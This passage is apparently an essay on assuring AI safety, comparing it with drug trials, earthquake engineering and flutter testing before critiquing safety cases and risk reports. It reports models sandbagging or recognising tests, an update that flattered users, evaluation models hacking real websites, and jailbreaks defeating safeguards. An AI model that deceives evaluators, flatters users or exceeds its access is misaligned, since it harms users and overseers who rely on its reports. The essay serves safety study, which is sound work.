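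Explosives engineers have a similar problem when chemists invent a more powerful explosive, but they can measure the energy it releases per kilogram and convert its weight into an equivalent weight of TNT. Developers can estimate how much computation a new training method saves on particular tests, but the saving may differ for other abilities. Even an exact conversion would not cap the harm a model could do, because a trained model can answer any number of requests, while an explosive can be used only once.

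### Other candidates

| Quantity | Can anyone measure it? | Does it cap harm? | Can it change unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Partly, since tests can miss abilities | Only if nobody can get more out of the model | Yes, through new prompts, tools or fine-tuning |
| Length of task | Yes, for the kinds of task tested | No | Yes, for the same reasons |
| Number of copies | Yes, on the operator's own machines | Only if each copy has its own cap | Yes, if someone steals the parameters |
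| Permissions | Yes, but indirect access is hard to trace | Yes, for actions that need the permission | Yes, when connected systems change |
| Spending limit | Yes, exactly | Only direct spending | Rarely, if a bank enforces it |
| Physical materials | Yes, for most chemicals and metals | Yes, for harm that uses them up | Yes, through theft or poor records, and microbes can multiply |

Measured capability is more directly related to harm than training computation is. If a model really can't design a weapon, no failure will make it design one, and some AI safety cases rely on arguments of this kind. But a test score gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, whereas the weight of an explosive gives an upper limit on the energy it can release. The score shows what the model did with the prompts the testers tried, and a different way of prompting can raise it, as chain-of-thought prompting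 did for maths scores without any change to the models.

The length of task that an agent can complete seems more promising because many serious crimes take weeks of skilled work, but an agent that usually fails at long tasks can still do harm. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a half-life of 8 hours would rarely finish a 40-hour task, but it would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A person could also divide a long task into short ones and check each result. Some harmful acts are short to begin with, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, which an agent can do with a single command.

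Counting copies helps if each copy has a limit. If 1,000 agents can each lose at most £500, together they can lose at most £500,000. Planners add up stacks of explosive in the same way when no barriers separate them. If barriers do separate the stacks, planners can use a smaller total, but copies of the same model have no such barrier against a prompt that works on all of them. Once someone publishes or steals the model's parameters, the original operator can no longer count the copies.

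Permissions limit which files an agent can read, which accounts it can use and which machines it can control. They cap an agent's reach only if something other than the model enforces them, such as an operating system that rejects forbidden commands. Operators can easily list the permissions they have granted, but an agent's real reach may be wider. It might find a password in a file it is allowed to read, or write code that someone later runs with greater privileges. Nobody had given OpenAI's models permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. An agent's reach can also grow without any change to the agent, for example when an engineer connects its database to a payment system.

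A spending limit is the nearest thing in software to a conservation law. A transfer between accounts leaves the total unchanged, and a prepaid card with £500 on it can't pay out £501. But the limit doesn't cap the harm, which depends on what the money buys. As AI gets cheaper, £500 also buys more of it. An agent that can borrow, sign contracts or trade shares can lose far more than its balance, so the operator would need to block those actions separately.

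Limits on physical materials rely on conservation laws. A group cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, however good its instructions are and whichever AI model wrote them, including an untested one. Preventing the production of plutonium is one of Haddon's examples of his first strategy. Material limits work less well against biological weapons, because a microbe can multiply from a tiny sample. They do not protect against harm that uses only ordinary materials, such as shutting down a hospital's computers.

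### Information is not used up

Most quantities that could cap AI harm lie outside the model, and there is a general argument that they must. A model's parameters and outputs are information, so people can copy them repeatedly without using them up, as they can with a recipe but not with a kilogram of explosive. If no stock inside the model runs down as it does harm, any cap must lie in what the AI is connected to, such as money, machines and materials.

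The argument is incomplete because running a model takes far more hardware than copying it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so running it requires at least ten processors with 200 gigabytes of memory each. A thief with only a laptop could store the file on an external drive but could hardly use it. The supply of processors therefore limits how many copies can run at once and how much they can write in an hour. This limit matters for harms that need a lot of output, such as flooding a website with fraudulent messages, but it offers no protection when one page of instructions is enough to cause harm.

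The conclusion also depends on what counts as a connection. A chatbot with no tools can only display text, but some readers will act on that text, using their own money, laboratories and passwords. A chatbot with a hundred million users is indirectly connected to everything those users can reach, so no list of its tools and accounts gives a useful upper limit on the harm it could cause.

The argument works best for an AI with a narrow job. Suppose an agent operates a warehouse crane whose motor can lift at most one tonne and whose frame limits the lift to 3 metres. However the model fails, a falling load releases at most about 29,000 joules, and an engineer can fence off the floor beneath it without studying the network. If the company then lets the agent send messages to staff, the fence no longer contains all the harm the agent could cause, because a worker who trusts a false message might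 open a gas valve on the other side of the building.

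## Medicines and earthquakes: assurance where prediction is poor

Most AI products have broader jobs than operating a crane, so nobody can simply contain the harm they might cause. Their developers can argue that society already accepts many things nobody can predict from first principles. Doctors prescribe medicines whose side effects no chemist could have calculated from the molecule, and millions of people live in Tokyo and Los Angeles although nobody can forecast the next large earthquake there. If trials and experience are enough to justify trusting medicines and buildings, perhaps they are enough for AI too.

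### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to CD28, a receptor on their surface. T cells normally need a second signal before they respond, but this antibody could activate them almost on its own. In animals it mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system, so its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

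The animal evidence looked reassuring. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys received weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks without falling ill. They had only a moderate rise in some cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to one another.

Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* describes how the company chose the first human dose. The company used a standard conversion to translate the monkeys' dose of 50 mg/kg into a human dose of 16 mg/kg. It divided that by ten for safety, giving 1.6 mg/kg, and then reduced the dose further to 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times less than the monkeys had received.

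That method starts from the highest dose that seems safe. Sims recommends also working out the lowest dose likely to have any effect. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration that occupies half of the receptors. For a man weighing 70 kilograms, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 milligrams, which gives a C of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. K was 1.88, so the drug would occupy about 90 per cent of the receptors. That might suit a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 activated its receptor, so the very first dose was close to the maximum effect. To occupy only 10 per cent, the dose would have had to be about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundred times lower.

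On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel gave infusions to eight healthy men at a London hospital, one every ten minutes. Six received the drug and two received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who later treated the six, describes what happened. The earliest symptom, a severe headache, came 50 minutes after an infusion, so at least four of the men had received the drug before anyone felt ill. All six then developed fever and low blood pressure as their immune cells released large amounts of cytokines. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care, and all survived.

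TeGenero had considered such a reaction unlikely but possible. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that the regulator's medical assessor did not question the time between dosing one volunteer and the next, or the plans for treating the reaction. An outside laboratory analysed the men's blood, and the doctors did not have its results as the crisis developed.

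Researchers took six years to work out why the monkey tests had been misleading, according to Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016) in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. The cause was a difference in the cells that carry the CD28 receptor. Certain T cells lose CD28 in monkeys as they mature into memory cells but keep it in humans, and those human cells released the cytokines. Early critics had suspected a small difference in the receptor itself, but the antibody binds to it equally well in both species. Tests on human blood cells had also missed the danger, because the cells respond to the antibody only after close contact with one another, as in body tissue. In the terms used for ship models, the company had matched the receptor but not the cells, which nobody knew mattered.

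### What regulators changed

In response, European regulators drafted a guideline for the first human trials of high-risk drugs (European Medicines Agency, *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation*). The 2007 draft based the starting dose on the lowest dose expected to have an effect, instead of the highest dose that appeared safe (CORDIS, *EMEA issues draft guidelines on clinical trials for potentially high-risk drugs*).

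A low starting dose doesn't remove the danger, because later doses have to reach the range in which the drug works. If researchers had started TGN1412 at 0.001 mg/kg and tripled the dose each time, they would have passed 0.1 mg/kg at the fifth increase. Applied Clinical Trials reported that in January 2016 one volunteer died and five others went to hospital during a French trial of another drug.

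The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) therefore covers the whole course of early trials:

- Researchers normally give each new dose to one person and wait before treating the rest of the group.
- They review the results of each group before they raise the dose, and take smaller steps where the effect rises steeply with the dose.
- They set a maximum exposure in advance.
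- In healthy volunteers, they stop dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same group.

If Parexel had treated one man and waited a day, it would have injured one man instead of six, even if nobody understood the monkeys' T cells.

### From a few volunteers to thousands of patients

If a drug passes this first stage, called phase 1, researchers test it in a larger group of patients in phase 2 to look for signs that it works and learn more about its side effects. In phase 3, they assign many patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results. Phase 4 takes place after the drug goes on sale.

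Later trial phases can reveal harm that takes time to develop. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had caused no toxic reactions in animals at a hundred times the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients treated for two or four weeks had raised no concern about their livers. In the thirteenth week of a phase 2 trial, a patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers stopped the trial, but more patients fell ill after their last dose. Attarwala reports that five died and two survived only with liver transplants.

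Trials also miss rare harms. Suppose that a drug causes some harm with probability p, and that none of n patients suffers it. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the evidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000, a calculation they call the rule of three. A drug that killed 1 patient in 10,000 would cause no deaths in a trial of that size about 74 per cent of the time, and would then kill about 100 of the first million people who took it. The same limit prevents engineers from showing by testing that flight software fails no more than once in 10⁹ hours.

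The Royal Statistical Society applies this reasoning to TGN1412. It criticises the company for treating the absence of a visible effect in small experiments as evidence of safety, and recommends assuming that a harm exists until the data rule it out. In April 2006 the British regulator reviewed 40 first trials of antibodies like TGN1412 that it had approved since May 2004. Even if all 40 had gone well, the rate of disasters in such trials could still have been as high as 7.5 per cent by the rule of three. The public reassurances after the accident relied mainly on the much longer record of conventional drugs.

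### Buildings that bend

Seismologists can't say when a fault will next produce a large earthquake, but they can estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur. In most regions, the number falls about tenfold for each additional unit of magnitude. A region with ten earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more per century should therefore have about one of magnitude 7 or more.

In seismic hazard analysis, engineers combine these rates with the chance that each kind of earthquake will shake a particular site too strongly. Suppose that earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 occur nearby once in 50 years and have a 5 per cent chance of doing so, while larger ones occur once in 500 years and have a 50 per cent chance. The yearly rate of excessive shaking is

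(1/50 × 0.05) + (1/500 × 0.5) = 0.002

or once in 500 years. Over 50 years, the chance is about 10 per cent, a level that many building codes have used for design.

Few owners could afford a building that such shaking would not damage. Engineers instead design certain parts, usually the ends of the beams, to bend permanently and absorb energy while the columns keep holding up the floors. The owner may have to demolish the building afterwards, but the people inside should survive.

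Both halves of the method have failed. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, inspectors found cracked welds in more than 100 steel-framed buildings whose joints were meant to bend. None of those buildings collapsed, and engineers redesigned the joints. In 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck a stretch of the Japanese coast where official assessments had put the maximum at about magnitude 8. The historical record was too short to include many earthquakes of that size.

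Earthquake engineers can predict more than the objection suggests. They can't predict when the ground will shake, but they can predict fairly well what a given amount of shaking will do to steel and concrete, and they can test full-size joints in a laboratory. Language models differ because the behavior of the product itself is hard to predict.

### Raising the speed in steps

Test pilots face an unpredictable product more directly when they check an aircraft for flutter, in which a wing bends and twists in a rhythm that draws energy from the air flowing past it. Any vibration dies away below a critical speed, but above that speed it grows and can tear the wing off within seconds. Engineers calculate the critical speed beforehand, but the calculation may be wrong.

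The pilot therefore starts at a speed well below it. A device shakes the wing, and instruments record the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping is 4 per cent at 300 knots, 3 per cent at 350 and 2 per cent at 400, a straight line through the results reaches zero at 500 knots. The pilot might try 420 next, and the engineers would check the new measurement before allowing anything faster.

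Damping usually falls before flutter begins, so engineers can use it as a warning. On some wings it falls very steeply near the critical speed, so they raise the speed in small steps and compare each result with their calculations. A flutter test relies on the damping measured on the actual wing, not on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always keep a smooth flow smooth. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on that problem in 2026.

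### The case for releasing AI in stages

AI developers use a similar procedure called staged release. They give a new model to their own staff, then to selected testers, then to a growing share of the public, and look for problems at each stage. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, partly to see whether people would misuse the smaller versions.

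Testing a new model is in some ways easier than testing a drug, because the model can be tried on far more cases than any drug trial includes. A company that handles a billion requests a day could send 1 per cent of them to the new model and have ten million results by the next day. If it could recognise every failure of a certain kind and found none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in ten million for similar requests.

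The developer also tests the same model it will release. TGN1412 failed because of a hidden difference between monkeys and people. A model's parameters, by contrast, are the same in testing and in use, although the requests and connected tools may differ. Copies of a model are also more uniform than batches of an antibody, which can vary in composition.

Developers can also withdraw a model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. By contrast, the liver damage caused by the drug fialuridine continued after hepatitis patients stopped taking it.

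Identical copies of a model fail on the same inputs, but this doesn't count against the comparison with medicines, because people can also react alike to a drug. All six men who received TGN1412 reacted to it, and none of the men given saline did. Treating one person first is useful because people's bodies are alike. Similarly, a developer who finds a fault in one copy of a model learns that the others have it too and can correct them all together.

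### Where the comparison breaks down

The agency's guideline requires the material used in the main animal studies to be representative of what volunteers will receive. Language models change much faster than medicines. When Kelly and colleagues published their paper, nearly all the models they had tested were at most about four months old. Google had already withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they used to develop the test, and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

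After an update, the developer can't simply add the old model's failure-free requests to the new model's record. Even narrow fine-tuning can change answers on unrelated subjects, as it did when researchers trained models on insecure code. A developer could keep one version unchanged for years, as drug companies do, but would then have to withhold improvements, including safety repairs. Frequent updates matter much less for failures that show up within a day than for slow harms, such as a security flaw that a model writes into a company's software and nobody discovers for a year.

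Some failures are also hard to recognise. The flattering version of GPT-4o had done well in trials with a small share of users, partly because people liked its answers. If a model gives someone useful instructions for a weapon, that user will not report it. In a drug trial, doctors examine every volunteer, while an AI developer often sees the conversation but not what happens afterwards. The person harmed may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

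A developer can partly reproduce a dose limit by restricting how many people use a model, how many requests each can make and what an agent may do. An agent could at first only read files, then edit copies, and later edit the originals. But where a single answer is enough to cause harm, giving a model to a hundredth of the users may not reduce the greatest possible harm.

Raising an agent's permissions in steps also resembles a flutter test, but the developer needs something to measure between steps. The developer could measure how often people have to correct the agent, or the probability it gives to a harmful action, but neither is an established equivalent of the damping measured in a flutter test. An agent that has made no mistakes with read-only access may never have faced the decision that matters once it can delete files.

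The greatest difference between neural networks and these other cases is that some users search a network for weaknesses. Where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on which buildings have the worst welds, so engineers can estimate risk from how often earthquakes have happened. Patients don't normally look for the combination of drugs that will harm them most. In medicine, too, a threat can adapt, because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and doctors respond by monitoring resistance and changing treatments. But resistance usually takes months or years to spread, whereas a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can reach thousands of people within hours.

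This undermines the rule of three. Ten million ordinary requests may not include an attack that somebody will invent next week and then use repeatedly. Developers can hire people to attack a model before release, but if those people fail to break it in a month, that is weak evidence about what many more attackers will find in a year. Once a developer has published the model's parameters, it also can't withdraw the copies.

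Developers can still borrow the earthquake engineers' method of designing a system so that one part can fail without losing the whole. If a company keeps its backups where an agent can't reach them, it can recover files the agent deletes, whatever the cause. Its engineers then need to understand the backup system about as well as structural engineers understand a steel joint, but they don't need to predict what the model will do.

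## What an AI safety case assumes in place of physical laws

Keeping backups out of an agent's reach protects a company's files, but a developer that releases a general-purpose model can't protect everything its users might damage, so at some point it has to make an argument about the model itself. The simplest is an inability argument, that the model could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and noted that developers were already relying largely on this reasoning, whether or not they stated it.

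Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. One of these is that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a string of text hidden in a practice system. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. Several steps in the argument work only if language models share some of the regularities that engineers find in steel.

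### Choosing which attacks to test

Nobody can test every attack, so the developer tests the easiest ones. The argument is that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people. Loads on a steel bar have such an order, because a bar that bends permanently under one load will also do so under any heavier one. But in Kelly's tests even the best models sometimes failed tasks that most people find easy, so a model might fail a basic attack and still help with a sophisticated one. The developer relies mainly on expert review to justify its choice of attacks, and experts may not know about methods that governments keep secret.

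The developer also can't test for attacks that nobody has invented. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the safety case or take the model offline. This depends on something like gradual degradation, because the first signs of trouble must appear early enough for someone to act. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

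### From test tasks to real attacks

The next step is to infer from a model's failure on the challenges that it would also fail at real attacks. This relies on continuity between tested and untested tasks, which is doubtful for models that can fail one version of a task and pass the others. The problem is especially serious for an inability argument because an attacker needs only one version that works. If a model fails all 40 challenges in a test, the rule of three implies that its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7.5 per cent, so a criminal who used it against 100 similar targets might break into seven or eight.

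Developers can ask experts how closely the challenges resemble real attacks, and can interpret the model's scores by comparing them with the results of people of known skill. But volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues also assume, without giving evidence, that they have identified every aspect of the tasks that matters.

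### Better prompts, better tools and hidden ability

A model may score low only because the testers failed to bring out its full ability. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend trying many prompts, adding tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning the model on the task until further effort brings little improvement. The developer must then assume that nobody else will find a much better method. They note that this assumption could fail because some groups keep their techniques secret and a government may have better training data than the testers. To allow for this, they propose setting the threshold for concern low enough to leave a safety margin.

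Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose margin covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case. Developers have no formula for choosing the size of that margin comparable to the one that tells an engineer that a steel bar twice as thick will sag one-eighth as much under the same load. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions for the sixfold scaling margin in its first safety policy. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, which it considered a minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting.

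Tests can also become too easy to support an inability argument. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The staff knew the work well, but they were judging their employer's product, and because they were colleagues, their errors may not have been independent.

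A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Steel bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, and an inability argument holds only if the model's performance is also unaffected by being measured. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. They suggested fine-tuning as a check, which they argued a model could not resist without a sudden jump in ability, and proposed watching for such jumps as models grow. The evidence against hidden ability therefore depends partly on abilities not appearing suddenly.

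Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It says this assessment could be wrong if, among other reasons, models change suddenly with scale or know they are being tested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with covert abilities might recognise. He also notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Multiplying the claims' separate chances of being wrong would therefore underestimate the risk, as it did for the two pumps on one switchboard.

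### From the tested model to the released one

A safety case covers the model that the developer tested. To extend it to an updated version, the developer must assume that small changes in the parameters have small or local effects. Fine-tuning on insecure code showed that this assumption may not hold.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* deals with this by stating the conditions under which its argument about Claude Opus 4 would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The conditions are a sensible limit on the claim, but someone still has to judge whether two models are similar enough. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds a product on another developer's model may not even control when the model changes.

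Reviews can also lag behind new models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The system card, or safety documentation, for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated four days later.

### When the model is able

Once a model is capable of a harmful task, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards: restricted access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards).

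Layers of safeguards help most if they fail independently. In its plan, Anthropic suggested using two of its own Claude models as monitors, but models from one family tend to share errors.

The best evidence for such safeguards comes from people and programs that try to break them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company compared the two on its classifiers for biological weapons. This is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but it still covers only attacks that have been tried.

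Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's disclosure that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Mowshowitz points to another disclosure, that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs regular checks that the monitoring works.

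### Are safety cases the right tool?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) values safety cases because developers can fit them to different models and safety methods. It wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. Researchers disagreed, for example, about whether such models would try to subvert their safeguards and whether people could still supervise them. AISI published partial sketches so that others could find the gaps.

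A sketch of a safety case can look more certain than it is. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used an example limit in theirs: a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A month later, Goemans and colleagues, including Buhl, rejected numerical limits for their own template because nobody could reliably compare test results with them. Admitting this is the best reply to the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, but without a numerical limit, reviewers have no clear standard for "safe enough".

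In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but neglected much of the practice. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts, identify hazards and change the design to reduce them. Aircraft are safe because of such decisions, and tests are only part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases are instead written after training and argue that testers found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template's step on novel attacks because it gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

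Goemans and colleagues can answer that they meant their template only for release decisions and as one part of a larger case. A deeper difficulty is that design changes reduce hazards predictably only when engineers know what the changes will do. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns that methods for hardware assume random failures with measured rates, while failures in software and AI come from the design. Khlaaf suggests defining the conditions in which an AI system should operate, as makers of self-driving cars do. This would help with a narrow product but rule out much of what people use a general chatbot for. Developers could still follow some of this advice now, for instance by deciding before training which dangerous subjects to leave out of the data.

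Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that no improvement in safety practice would be enough. According to Yao, safety engineers need a full list of hazards, a complete specification, tests that cover all the conditions of use, and predictable behaviour, and they have none of these for AI. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, so they also can't list all the ways to break them.

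The last point is an obstacle, but Yao counts a system as safe only if someone proves it harmless on every possible input, and engineers don't hold reactors to that standard. Britain's nuclear inspectors, for example, compare radiation doses with benchmarks that depend on how often a fault would occur. Yao also proves that no efficient method can check every possible network, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, but this doesn't rule out checking particular networks or building ones that are easier to check.

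One of Yao's central proofs also fails. It is meant to show that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so training would never find one. Yao counts a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Suppose ε is 1, a network has a margin of 3, and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of change in the parameters. Every network less than 0.2 units away is also safe, and together those networks fill a positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety limit.

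Yao's best defence of the worst-case standard is that a capable AI with bad goals would search for the rare inputs where safeguards fail. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from a similar concern but doubts that safety engineering is the right model. He argues that its main difficulty is managing huge numbers of parts that engineers understand, whereas an AI product is a fairly simple arrangement of parts that nobody understands, and the danger comes from adversaries, who may be users or the AI itself.

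The best reply is that an adversary changes the evidence a safety case needs, but setting out the argument is just as useful. AISI expects a case to show that a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards, failed to do so, and to give reasons to think the team was skilled and motivated enough. But Shlegeris is right that safety cases involving an adversary have less of a track record. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that engineers have usually kept safety cases separate from security cases, and that security cases face practical problems.

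### From safety cases to risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has argued that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence of risk throughout development. Anthropic has since moved closer to Greenblatt's position.

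In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model passed a certain threshold in AI research ability, the company also had to write an "affirmative case", in effect a safety case about misaligned goals. When Anthropic published a trial version in 2025, it called such documents "uncharted territory" and knew of no complete example from any frontier developer. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold.

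Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this structure and adds rules for outside review. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Google DeepMind's framework included a "safety case with red team validation" in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues still cited its use of safety cases in 2026.

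The August risk report contains claims, evidence and limitations, much like a safety case. The main difference is that a safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable before going ahead, while a risk report can simply give the developer's estimate of the risk. It therefore matters a lot who checks the estimate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

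METR had extensive non-public data for its November review. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met the next day because of what it expected from future models. The company was extrapolating its own rate of progress and had no test result showing that the threshold had been crossed. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,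 2026).
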